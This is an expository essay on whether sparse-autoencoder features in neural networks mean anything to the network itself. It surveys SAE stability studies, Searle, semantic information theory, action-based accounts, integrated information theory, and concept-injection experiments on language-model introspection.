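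Leask and colleagues compared eight sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on one layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 entries, and found that smaller dictionaries are incomplete as well as coarser. They added entries from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the entry was supplying something the smaller SAE had missed. If it got worse, the entry was mostly repeating what was already there. Entries with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction. The SAE with 1,536 entries had 657 with no close counterpart in the 768-entry SAE, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

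Larger dictionaries can also merge separate features into one entry. Suppose a layer represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE could have six entries, one for each colour and shape, and use two at a time. With nine entries, one for each combination such as "blue square", it would need only one at a time. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions, each at strength 1, the penalty on active entries is 2*λ*. A single "blue square" entry reaches the same point at strength √2, so the penalty falls to about 1.41*λ*. Training then favours the combinations, even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

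Leask and colleagues looked for features that combine simpler ones by training a second sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the feature directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. The second SAE described each direction using about 4 of its own 2,304 features. It broke the direction for Albert Einstein into features for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

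But the second SAE explained only 55.47% of the variance in the original directions, so it would overstate the result to say that "Einstein" is nothing more than these parts. The breakdown does show that the first SAE's entries are often not atomic. Leask and colleagues conclude that a single correct dictionary size is unlikely, and leave open whether some other method could find a unique set of units.

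### Features that change between runs

Even at a fixed size, an SAE's features depend partly on the random numbers its training starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on Llama 3 8B from different starting values and found that two runs shared only 30% of their features. Smaller models tended to have more features in common.

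Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each feature reappears across training runs. They trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 entries, on one layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order and varying only the starting values. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52.2% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 9.8% in at most 5%.

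The stable features had more effect on the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features were active less often, but the reconstruction and predictions still worsened less. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in the automatic descriptions of 38.9% of unstable features but only 11.3% of stable ones.

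Although individual unstable features seldom came back, the region of activation space that they covered did. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one SAE learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3)

Each SAE has three perpendicular feature directions, and weighted sums of either set can reach every point in the same three-dimensional space. But the highest cosine between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 2/3, below the researchers' threshold of 0.7, so by their test the two SAEs have no features in common.

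Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect in artificial data with known directions. They placed 80 directions freely in a 32-dimensional space and another 20 in a single plane. Their runs recovered the first 80 nearly every time, but those in the plane only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding into a smaller subspace can make features unstable, though the researchers don't claim that it explains every unstable feature in GPT-2. The unstable features there occupied a much larger region, equivalent by their measure to 59–65% of the layer's dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable features.

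Even after longer training on 10 billion tokens of text, about 8% of features were still unstable. Changing the type of SAE had more effect. An SAE with the simple penalty from the earlier formula had 0.3% unstable features and 81.0% stable ones, but it explained only 83.3% of the variance, compared with 89.2% for the main type with a similar number of active entries.

Stability is useful evidence because it distinguishes trained networks from random ones. In random networks, most stable features disappeared, even though automatic descriptions could still score well. But a direction could also recur in every run because the data and the sparsity penalty always favour it. For example, "blue square" might be perfectly stable in a large SAE even if the network handles colour and shape separately. Researchers still have to intervene on a stable feature to find out whether the network uses it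 as a unit.

### Explaining a network without a single decomposition

A pluralist can accept all these results and deny that interpretability needs one correct list of features. A geographer may divide a country by rainfall, language or voting district, and none of these divisions makes the others false. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* similarly treats neurons, features, circuits and patterns across whole populations as levels of description that don't exclude one another. It recommends treating the choice of level as a hypothesis that depends on what researchers want to explain. In the prefrontal cortex, for instance, researchers could still decode what an animal's task required after leaving out the neurons that individually responded to those requirements. A study of single neurons would have missed part of how the population represented them.

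Leask and colleagues are pluralists in practice, since they advise researchers to try several sizes of SAE and use the one that suits their task. A division into "blue square", "red square" and so on may be enough for someone who wants to check how a model behaves in each case. Similarly, a programmer can write a test for each kind of input and find errors whether or not those kinds match the variables in the program.

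This answer works well for researchers who want to predict or test a model. It is less complete as an account of what features mean to the network, because the researchers' purposes don't determine how later layers use those features. Two decompositions can reconstruct the same activations equally well but imply different things about what those layers respond to. Freeborn's two receivers suggest a test in which researchers remove the information about shape and check whether later layers still respond appropriately to blue. If they do, the network uses "blue" on its own. If the response to colour disappears too, the network has learned combinations of colour and shape, and only the researchers distinguish "blue" as a separate part.

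## Meaning as what matters to the system

Even if later layers respond to "blue" on its own, so that the network uses it as a unit, some philosophers would deny that it means anything to the network. The parts of a clock affect one another in the right ways to keep time, but the time doesn't matter to the clock. These philosophers disagree about what the clock lacks: a mind, a need to keep itself going, the ability to act and see what happens, or a certain kind of physical organisation.

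### Searle and the observer

John Searle held that the information in a computer exists only relative to an observer. A banknote's weight does not depend on what anyone thinks, but the note has value only because people treat it as money. Searle thought that a computer's voltages likewise do not depend on observers, but that they count as 0s and 1s, or stand for horses, only because people interpret them that way.

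John Searle argued that even running a program depends on an observer. A wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements matches the steps of a word processor, if someone is free to choose which movements count as which steps. If running a program only requires such a match, the wall is running a word processor too.

The usual reply is that the wall matches only one run of the program, which someone picked out afterwards. If a typist had pressed a different key, a computer would have shown a different letter, but we can't learn from the pairing what the wall would have done. H passes this test because turning it on raises the score for "horse" and turning it off lowers it. This would still be true if the researcher relabelled H "violin" or swapped the words "on" and "off" in her notes.

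Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, defend Searle against replies of this kind. They accept that researchers can tie the variables of a computational model to the working parts of a mechanism, but argue that someone still has to decide what counts as a state, where the system ends, and how its states map onto the variables. They are right, and H's researcher has to decide how strong an activation must be to count as "on". But a surveyor also decides where a hill begins and whether to measure it in metres or feet, and her opinion doesn't affect its height. Similarly, once the researcher has defined "on", she can't choose what happens when she turns H on.

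Causal use therefore doesn't depend on interpretation. Learned function seems not to either, because training strengthened H's connections for reasons that anyone could recover from the training record. Searle, however, thought that functions, like money, depend on an observer. In his view, it is a fact that hearts pump blood, but saying that they are *for* pumping blood assumes that survival is worth having. A defender of functions can drop that assumption by defining what a part is for as whatever selection or training favoured it for doing. H can then be wrong about a cow at dusk even if nobody is observing it. But "wrong" now means only that H departed from what training reinforced, not that anything has gone badly for the network.

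The physiologist Gerhard Werner reached a view close to Searle's through laboratory work. In 1965 he and Vernon Mountcastle found that the number of impulses in a touch fibre could reliably distinguish 8 intensities of stimulus (3 bits). In *Letting the Brain Speak for Itself* (2011), Werner points out that the observer in such experiments chooses the scales for both the stimulus and the response, so a good match between the two doesn't show that either scale matters to the animal. His claim is weaker than Searle's because it allows that some other measure might matter to the animal.

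Searle regarded brains as machines and allowed that other machines with equivalent causal powers could think. But he denied that running the right program is enough for thought, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. A simulated calculation is a real calculation, however, so the comparison supports his view only if simulating meaning, like simulating rain, doesn't produce the real thing.

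### Information a system needs in order to survive

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) try to define what matters to a system without mentioning minds. They call a system's correlation with its environment *syntactic* information. *Semantic* information is the part of that correlation that the system causally needs in order to keep existing.

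To apply this, Kolchinsky and Wolpert need a measure of how well the system is maintaining itself at some later time, which they call its viability, *V*. An obvious choice is the probability that the system is still in a state in which it can maintain itself. Nobody can list those states even for a bacterium, so they mostly use the negative of the system's entropy. Only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium, so if its entropy is high, meaning its state is very uncertain, it is probably dead. Low entropy doesn't guarantee viability, though, because a system can also be reliably in a state that isn't viable.

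They then ask what would happen without the correlation. Let *p*(*x*, *y*) be the probability that the system starts in state *x* and the environment in state *y*. The intervention replaces it with *p*(*x*)*p*(*y*). Each state is as common as before, but the two no longer go together, as when H's researcher shuffled her pictures. The viability value of the information is

Δ*V* = *V*(actual) − *V*(scrambled)

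Moving rocks at random between fields would not make them crumble any sooner, so Δ*V* is close to zero for rocks. It is also low for a hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean. It is higher for a bird that has hidden its winter food, because the bird is more likely to starve if someone moves it to a different forest.

A toy example shows the arithmetic. Every day an animal's food is on the left or the right, equally often, and the animal has a memory that points to the correct side 90% of the time. It has time to search only one side. It survives the day with probability 0.95 if it eats and 0.35 if it doesn't. If it searches where its memory points, its chance of survival is

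0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.89

After scrambling, the memory still points left half the time, but it is right only by luck:

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.65

So the information has a viability value of 0.24. The memory carries 0.53 bits about the food, the same as H carries about horses.

Suppose the animal also remembers ten 1-bit details of the night sky that don't affect what it does. It now has 10.53 bits of information about its surroundings, but scrambling the ten bits about the sky would leave its chance of survival at 0.89. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define the amount of semantic information as the least information that an intervention can leave in place without changing the system's viability. Here that is 0.53 bits, or about 5% of the total.

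This procedure can also reveal something about content. Kolchinsky and Wolpert simulated an agent that starts in the middle of five locations and knows exactly which one holds food, so it has log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. It can eat from one step away, so it doesn't need to distinguish between the three central locations. Scrambling those distinctions leaves 1.37 bits, and the agent does just as well. An observer could decode five locations from the agent's state, but its survival depends only on whether the food is near, far to the left or far to the right.

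The definition handles error less well. Imagine an animal that always searches the side its memory points away from. Its chance of survival is 0.41, and scrambling would raise it to 0.65, so the value of its information is −0.24. Kolchinsky and Wolpert treat a negative value as a case of misrepresentation. But this animal's memory is as accurate as before, and the fault seems to lie in how it uses the memory. Their measure for single states comes closer to the ordinary notion of a mistake. On a day when the first animal's memory points left and the food is on the right, it gives

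log₂(0.05 / 0.25) ≈ −2.32 bits

and on a day when they agree it gives about +0.85. These values average to 0.53 bits over all days.

Because the definition ignores the past, it would apply even to Swampman from the moment the lightning struck.

The definition may still depend on an observer, because Kolchinsky and Wolpert grant that the scientist chooses the measure of viability, the boundary of the system, the timescale and the starting probabilities. They reply that viability applies to any physical system, unlike a goal that suits only one situation, and that a system must stay in existence to achieve almost any other goal. They also hope that researchers will eventually be able to derive these choices from the system's own dynamics.

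In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) first applied the idea to a standard model of an animal looking for food. Their simulated forager burns fuel at a constant rate, dies when the fuel runs out, and turns towards any food its sensor detects. They scrambled its information by adding noise to the direction of the turn, and ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 200 noise levels. The forager could lose a good deal of precision about where its food was with little effect on its expected lifetime, but above a critical noise level its lifetime fell sharply. Sowinski and colleagues describe viability as internal to the system, unlike a loss function that an engineer imposes. That is reasonable for an animal, but in the simulation they decided what counted as death. *The Physics of Life* (2025) mentions synthetic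 cells as a possible test outside simulations.

### What viability could be for a trained network

The horse classifier is a file of weights that a computer uses to process pictures. Scrambling the connection between H and the pictures would not change the file's chance of still existing a minute later, so over that minute the classifier is like the rock.

Over a year the result could be different. If the network started calling sofas horses, its owners would probably delete it, so its information about horses helps keep it in existence. Taken literally, the formula counts that information as semantic. But people also throw away thermometers that stop tracking the temperature, and few would say that the temperature matters to a thermometer. Kolchinsky and Wolpert distinguish autonomous agents, which actively maintain themselves, from other systems, but the formula for Δ*V* only compares how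 well a system lasts with and without the correlation, so it doesn't include that distinction.

The obvious alternative to viability is performance on the task. Suppose the classifier outputs "horse" exactly when H is on, and so is correct on about 90% of the researcher's 200 pictures. If she replaces H's state on each picture with its state on another picture chosen at random, accuracy falls to about 50%, so the information in H contributes 40 percentage points of accuracy. This is a sensible measurement, but it is a form of ablation, which already showed that the network uses H. Calling the result "meaning" adds no evidence about what matters to the network. Kolchinsky and Wolpert reject such measures, including prediction error, because the information they pick out has meaning for the scientist who assigned the goal.

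Researchers have nonetheless broadened the definition in this direction. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) covers information a system needs to "achieve its goal or maintain its existence", and measures viability by the capacity of a molecular communication channel. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) distinguishes information that is merely present from information whose use contributes to a specified function. Both approaches are useful for engineering, but somebody has to specify the goal or function.

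Bartlett (2024), in *Causal Leverage Density*, drops viability for a different reason. A neural network may have no intrinsic connection to survival, and even for living things, survival leaves out much of what people find meaningful. The Buddha's teachings, for example, changed history without obviously helping him or his descendants to survive. Bartlett instead scrambles some information and measures how much the probabilities of the system's future states change, per bit scrambled. The measure of change, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the scrambling makes no difference and positive otherwise.

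Bartlett's measure works for any network, but it can't distinguish help from harm. If the possible futures are just "alive" and "dead", the divergence is about 0.06 bits for the animal that follows its memory and 0.04 bits for the one that does the opposite. Both numbers are positive, although the memory keeps one animal alive and helps to kill the other. So the measure comes closer to measuring causal use than to measuring anything that could go well or badly for the system.

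Another approach is to build a network whose classifications have consequences for the network itself. In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) trained a network to classify handwritten digits that could change its learning rate (the size of the steps it takes in training). The digits 0 to 4 lower the rate and 5 to 9 raise it. Every so often, the network classifies a digit, simulates how accurate it would be on recent examples with the changed rate, and "ingests" the digit only if the change would improve its accuracy. Man and colleagues compare this to telling coffee from beer when one needs a drink to regulate one's alertness.

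They tested the network while repeatedly changing the labels, for example by swapping "zero" and "nine". With no swaps, an ordinary network with a constant learning rate was slightly more accurate than the self-regulating network. With a swap every 100 digits, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to nearly chance level, while the self-regulating network kept learning.

Man and colleagues conclude that accurate classification is desirable to the network itself, since a mistake could lead it to take in a harmful digit. Their published pseudocode only partly supports this, because it changes the learning rate according to the network's own classification of the digit. If the network mistakes a 3 for an 8, the rate goes up as it would for a real 8. The network does depend on its learning rate, but a digit affects that rate only through the network's classification. The designers could easily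 make the true digit determine the effect instead, and a misclassification could then damage the network's ability to learn. Even then, they would have chosen to protect accuracy. One can argue that evolution similarly fixed what animals need, but a starving animal stops existing, while a network with a bad learning rate only performs badly.

### Learning what a signal means by acting

Mark Bickhard, a philosopher and psychologist, objects to any theory in which the basic representations are encodings. Like Brette, he thinks that a code is informative only to someone who already knows what it stands for. If every state in a mind were an encoding, someone inside would need to know what the states stand for, and that knowledge would have to be explained too.

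Bickhard proposes that representation begins with anticipating the results of action. When a frog sees a fly, its internal state prepares it to flick its tongue in a certain direction and then eat. If the tongue comes back empty, the anticipation was false, and the frog's nervous system can register the failure. This is an advantage over theories that base error on evolutionary history, which the frog can't access. Bickhard says the frog only needs to be set for a certain internal result, such as the signals that normally follow eating. If it had to represent food beforehand, he would be assuming what he wants to explain.

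One difficulty is that this seems to make the anticipation about the frog's own signals rather than the fly. It is also harder to see how anticipated actions could give content to thoughts about dinosaurs or prime numbers. Bickhard's approach is more convincing for things that an animal can grasp, eat or bump into, and he would have to build other contents from those.

In *Subjective physics*, Brette (2013) works out what an organism could learn from its senses and movements alone. His main example is a robot with two microphones. When something makes a sound, the signal from one microphone is a delayed copy of the signal from the other. An engineer who knows how far apart the microphones are can calculate the direction of the source from the delay. The robot doesn't know that distance, and if someone had swapped the wires, it couldn't even tell left from right.

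A robot that can't move can still learn, for instance, that the next sound from the same source will have the same delay. Brette calls this weak knowledge, because it predicts only further sensations. If the robot can turn its head, it can also learn how each movement changes the delay. It can then locate the source by the movement that would make the two signals identical. Brette calls knowledge about the effects of actions strong knowledge. He calls a statement such as "the source is at 30 degrees" metaphysical for the robot, because nothing it could sense or do would count against the statement. Subjective physics is the set of laws left after removing such statements.

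*Meaning vs. Information, Prediction vs. Memory, and Question vs. Answer* (Choe, 2019) makes the same point with the example of a person in a dark room who can see only four light bulbs. Each bulb lights up when a camera outside the room is pointing at a line at a particular angle (0°, 45°, 90° or 135°). Choe argues that she could never find out what the bulbs mean just by watching them. But suppose she has a joystick that moves the camera, and the camera is pointing at a long line tilted at 45°, so the second bulb is on. If she moves the stick along that diagonal, the camera follows the line and the bulb stays on, but if she moves it in any other direction, the bulb goes off. She can conclude that the bulb stands for the direction of movement that leaves it on.

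She can learn more by watching than Choe suggests. If the camera often passed over slowly turning lines, she would notice that some bulbs tend to follow others, and could work out that the four form a circle. But the order would still leave eight ways to match orientations to bulbs, just as the circle of weekdays left several ways to match days. The joystick lets her choose between them.

However, it does so only because she already knows which way her hand is moving. If she had a row of unmarked buttons instead, she could learn that the second bulb stays on when she presses button B, but not that the bulb or the button has anything to do with 45°. That fits Brette's account, in which the robot knows directions only in terms of its own movements. Action connects signals to other signals that the system controls. Whether this is enough for meaning depends on whether the signals it controls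 need a meaning of their own.

Searle would have said that connecting a program to sensors and motors isn't enough to give its symbols meaning. He imagined the man from the Chinese Room running the program of a robot with a camera and motors. The camera gives the man more symbols and the motors respond to the symbols he hands back, but he still understands none of them. Bishop and Nasuto cite a recent version of this argument by Alexander Lerchner. He argues that a robot's sensors turn physical forces into numbers, its program manipulates the numbers, and its motors turn them back into forces, so the program never interacts with the world directly.

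Much the same is true of a brain. The optic nerve delivers electrical pulses to the visual cortex, not light, and the muscles receive pulses too. If converting inputs and outputs into signals cut a system off from meaning, it would cut people off as well. Bishop and Nasuto would answer that living tissue is different because it maintains itself through its metabolism. That may be right, but then the argument depends on metabolism, not on the gap between sensor and program.

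### Whether a language model acts

Brette and Choe wrote before language models could run programs, but their conditions are fairly easy to apply to such models. During initial training, a language model predicts text that somebody else has already written, and its guesses do not affect what comes next. In Brette's terms, it can acquire only weak knowledge this way, though possibly a great deal of it.

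When the model generates text, each token it produces becomes part of its next input. This loop provides no new information about the world, because it only returns the model's own output. A user's reply is more informative because it depends on both the model's output and a person outside the model.

Tool use comes closer to action. Suppose a model writes a program, runs it, and receives a message that a file is missing. It creates the file and runs the program again. The message depended on the model's action and the state of the computer, and it changed what the model did next. If an internal state had predicted that the program would work, the message let the system itself detect that the prediction was false, as Bickhard requires. Researchers could look for such a prediction by shifting the state towards predicting failure and seeing whether the model then checks for the file before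 running the program.

Anything a model learned this way would mainly concern files, programs and messages. It would add little meaning to the model's feature for horses, because hardly any of the model's actions have results that depend on horses. A robot that feeds horses would be a better candidate for having a meaningful horse feature. So it may be a mistake to ask in general whether a language model acts, because the answer could differ between features.

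In reinforcement learning, the results of a model's actions shape its weights, so the model keeps the states that helped it act well. Choe can't object that this is mere reward-seeking, because his own laboratory used reinforcement learning to test the idea behind the dark room, rewarding a simple agent for movements that left its internal state unchanged. Man and colleagues set a stricter standard, distinguishing their network's regulation of itself from the pursuit of "some arbitrary 'reward'". A language model that learns to produce answers people like has learned about the consequences of its actions, but it fails this stricter standard because those consequences don't affect anything it depends on to keep functioning. Bickhard's frog meets both standards, which makes it easy to overlook the difference between them.

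### Meaning as a system's own causal structure

Integrated information theory (IIT), which Giulio Tononi developed as a theory of consciousness, makes meaning depend on neither survival nor action. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024), in *Shannon information and integrated information*, identify the meaning of a state with how it feels, and how it feels with the system's causal power over itself. The theory begins with properties that it takes every experience to have, such as being unified and having a definite content, and then looks for physical systems with corresponding causal properties. In outline, the procedure is as follows:

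1. Set the system's units to each of their possible states and record what happens next.
2. For each group of units, compare its causal power over itself with what would remain if someone cut it in two at its weakest point. The loss measures how integrated the group is.
3. Find the group for which the loss is greatest. IIT calls this a complex, and no group that overlaps with it counts.
4. Work out what every subset of the complex causes and is caused by, and how these causes and effects overlap.

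The structure that results from the last step is the meaning of the complex's present state. The structure's total size, Φ, measures how much meaning or experience there is.

Two units, P and Q, are integrated if each copies the other's last state, because cutting the connection in either direction changes how the pair affects itself. If Q copies P but sends nothing back, a cut in the direction from Q to P makes no difference, so the pair isn't integrated. Signals in the horse classifier go only from input to output, so H belongs to no complex. H would mean nothing to the classifier in this sense even if an engineer built it out of physical units and wires.

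Adding loops to the program wouldn't help, because IIT applies to the physical parts that run it. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi hold that digital computers have the wrong architecture for high Φ, whatever the software. A few transistors might form a complex with a trivially small Φ, but it would have nothing to do with horses. In one of their examples, two AI programs exchange messages perfectly but convey no meaning, because neither program has any. If IIT is right, the evidence from probes, ablation and training history has no bearing on whether features mean something to a network on an ordinary chip. Features could mean something to the same network if it ran on hardware with dense physical feedback.

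IIT can also conflict sharply with Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition when applied to living things. Circuits in the brainstem monitor a person's blood pressure, and she could die if someone scrambled that information. The information is highly meaningful by that definition, but Zaeemzadeh and Tononi say it means nothing to her because she doesn't feel it. They say the same of the cerebellum, which has four times as many neurons as the cerebral cortex. Researchers can decode sensations, movements and even emotions from it, yet a person who loses it has much the same experiences as before.

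The two theories partly describe different things. In IIT, the environment helps explain how a brain came to have its structure but plays no part in what its present state means. Seeing a horse and hallucinating one could therefore have the same meaning. That may be correct about how the two experiences feel, but it doesn't explain why someone hallucinating is wrong about what is in front of her.

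IIT is highly controversial, and in 2023 more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling it pseudoscience. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed in 2014 that a large enough grid of simple logic gates would have a higher Φ than a human brain, although it would do nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious, but many critics took the result as a reason to reject the theory. Functionalists, who think that having a mind depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of, also reject the claim that two machines with the same behaviour and the same program could differ completely in what they mean.

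Another objection, raised by Adrien Doerig and colleagues in 2019, is about testing. They pointed out that for any network with loops, there is a network without loops that gives the same outputs for the same inputs over any limited period. According to IIT, only the network with loops has experience, but both would produce the same outputs in every experiment, including any reports of experience. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi reply to doubts of this kind that researchers can test the theory on human consciousness, for instance by asking whether it explains why people can lose the cerebellum and still have experiences. Such evidence could support IIT's account of the brain, but its conclusions about digital computers would still be an extrapolation, because nobody has an independent way to check whether a computer's states feel like anything.

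## Whether a model can recognise its own features

Researchers can more easily check whether a language model detects its own states and reports them correctly. If it does, its features might mean something to it in the sense that it can recognise them.

The horse classifier's later layers respond to H, but only the researcher connects H with the word "horse". Suppose instead that a language model has a feature for horses, and that this feature, when active, can cause the model to answer that it is thinking about horses. Searle and Brette object that talk of information assumes an observer who interprets it, but this model supplies the label itself, so it seems to be its own observer.

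However, the label is a word. If the model's word "horse" is about horses only for the people who read it, linking a feature to that word doesn't make the feature about horses for the model. A correct report can show that the model has access to one of its states, but what that state represents still depends on whatever gives the model's words their content, such as training or contact with the world.

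### Content without report, and report without access

A state can have content even if the system can't report it. A frog can't describe what it sees, but the theories that explain error by function all treat its visual state as representing something. People with blindsight respond to things they report not seeing. One could reply that the visual states in blindsight mean something only to parts of the brain, not to the person. That would preserve a link between report and meaning for the whole system, but it would imply that nothing means anything to a frog unless the frog can recognise its states without reporting them. A model's failure to report a feature is therefore only weak evidence about what the feature represents.

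A correct report doesn't guarantee access either. Language models learn from text in which people describe their thoughts, so they can write such descriptions whatever their own states are. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, because its developers trained it to give that answer. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, requires four things of an introspective report:

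- Accuracy: the description of the state is true.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
- Internality: this influence doesn't pass through text the model has already written. A model that has produced three paragraphs about horses can infer from them that horses are on its mind, but so can anyone else who reads them.
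- Metacognitive representation: the model registers internally that it is in the state before or while it reports it.

The last requirement, metacognitive representation, excludes some reports that meet the other three. If researchers stimulate a feature for love and ask a model what it is thinking about, it may write "I am thinking about love" without recognising the state, simply because the stimulation makes the word "love" likely. Lindsey has no direct test for this requirement. He tests it indirectly by asking the model whether it detects anything unusual, because making "love" more likely doesn't by itself make the model answer "yes".

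### Privileged access

Internality is closely related to privileged access. A model has privileged access to its own states if it can identify them more reliably than an outsider with the same computing power and no special knowledge could. To test for this, researchers must compare the model with an outsider. If a second model can predict all of the first model's self-reports, those reports are no evidence of privileged access.

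In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on the first one's outputs to make the same predictions. The first model's predictions were more accurate. They argued that it must have used privileged access to its own representations.

But the two models differ in more than their access. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song, Hu and Mahowald point out that models with different training data or built-in tendencies may predict each other badly for that reason alone. A third model trained on nearly the same data as the first might predict the first model well just by doing what it would do itself. Song and colleagues found that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and that a model had no advantage in predicting itself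 beyond what this similarity would explain. A fair test therefore needs an outsider that resembles the model as closely as possible.

Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, but prefers to call this self-modelling. A person can work out what she would order in a restaurant by imagining the menu, without observing anything about her current state. He mentions a similar case from earlier research, in which the mechanism that determined whether a model knew of a person seemed separate from those that retrieved facts about that person. The model could therefore correctly say, without inspecting what it remembered, that it didn't recognise a name.

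### Injecting a concept

Lindsey's main experiments, first published in October 2025, avoid the need for an outsider by changing a state directly and checking whether the report changes. The procedure for a word such as "bread" is as follows:

1. Ask the model to "Tell me about bread" and record the activations at one layer just before it answers. Subtract the average activations for the same request about other words. The difference is the concept vector, *v*.
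2. In a new conversation, explain that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's activations. Then ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.
3. Inject the concept by steering with *v* at the same layer, from just before the question until the answer ends.
4. Have another language model grade the answer. It counts as a success if it is coherent, claims to detect a thought, names the right concept, and makes the claim before naming the concept.

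Only the question about detection goes beyond ordinary steering.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. Other Claude models in public use succeeded less often. None of these models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Variants trained to avoid refusing requests sometimes gave many false alarms. Models trained only to predict text also gave many, and overall did no better than chance.

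If half the trials contain an injection, and a model answers "yes" in 20% of those and never in the rest, its answers carry about 0.11 bits of information about whether a trial contained an injection, out of a possible 1 bit. A "yes" makes an injection certain, but a "no" only lowers its probability from 50% to about 44%.

Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and the model didn't answer "yes" any more often. This suggests that the injection doesn't simply make the model more inclined to say "yes". The injection might instead make the model more likely to write about bread, and claiming to detect a thought would be the easiest way to bring bread up. To test this, Lindsey changed the question so that a model which detected nothing could discuss any concept. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

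In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean", and the answer denied any injected thought but then remarked that the ocean was calm. The feature was clearly affecting the text, but the model didn't report it. At high strengths, the concept took over the answer completely. Opus 4.1 also described its detections in detail, for example as overly intense or out of place, but Lindsey regards only the detection and the concept's name as verified.

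### Detecting a change without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that the models detect that something has happened to them without having access to what it was. On this account, the models name the concept correctly because the injection continues while they write, steering them towards "bread" whether or not they have recognised anything. Lindsey also thought that the detection needed explaining more than the naming, since steered models often talk about the concept. He suggested that a mechanism for detecting anomalies might explain the detection.

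Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment on two large models with publicly available weights, using 821 concepts. The table shows the range of results across layers, averaged over injection strengths and excluding incoherent answers.

| Model | Claimed to detect a thought | Named the right concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6–53.9% | 1.3–13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% | 0 of 50 |

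The false-alarm figures come from few trials. With no false alarms in 30 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%. But the gap between detecting a thought and naming it is large, and Lederman and Mahowald give four reasons to think the two abilities are separate.

The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concepts. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Qwen's other wrong guesses also tended to be concrete, pleasant things. If the model had partial access to the injected concept, injecting "bread" should produce near misses such as "flour" more often than "apple".

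A hint also improved naming more than detection. In the original experiment, the model's reply to the explanation was "Ok." Replacing this with the name of the concept, such as "Bread.", raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points at a single layer, and its detection rate by at most 11.4 points. Without an injection, the hint caused no false alarms.

In another version, the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer. Detection hardly changed, but at later layers Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into an answer on average, while correct ones took up to about 43, depending on the layer. Lederman and Mahowald take this to mean that steering takes time to overcome the default guess.

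They compare the result to Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 account of human introspection, in which people often invent plausible explanations of their own behaviour. Whether or not the comparison is right, a model's ability to detect that something is there without identifying it offers little support for the idea that features mean something to the model.

Even the evidence for detection depends on the layer and the wording. At many layers, models under injection were as likely to claim that a different model had received a thought as to claim that they had received one themselves. At one of the layers without this problem, Qwen claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than the detection rate at the same layer, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some detection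 is genuine. There were also signs of detection in trials where the models answered "no". The odds of "yes" in their middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but later layers suppressed them.

### Replies to Lederman and Mahowald

The strongest reply comes from *Latent Introspection* (2026), by Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues. They injected a concept into a model early in a conversation, stopped the injection, and later had the model pick the concept from a list of nine. Perfect accuracy would give log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits of information about the concept. The models' choices gave between 0.52 and 1.66 bits in all 24 conditions, so some information about the concept must have remained.

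Lederman and Mahowald answer that the effects of an injection can persist without the model recognising them. The earlier "bread" may simply make "bread" the likeliest choice from the list, much as a person who has just heard a word may choose it without knowing why. *Latent Introspection* concedes that an anomaly detector combined with a persistent effect could produce both results. It also discusses evidence that models can't reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a matching change to the text they read. It responds that changing the text changes the activations too, so a model might have access to a state and misidentify only its source.

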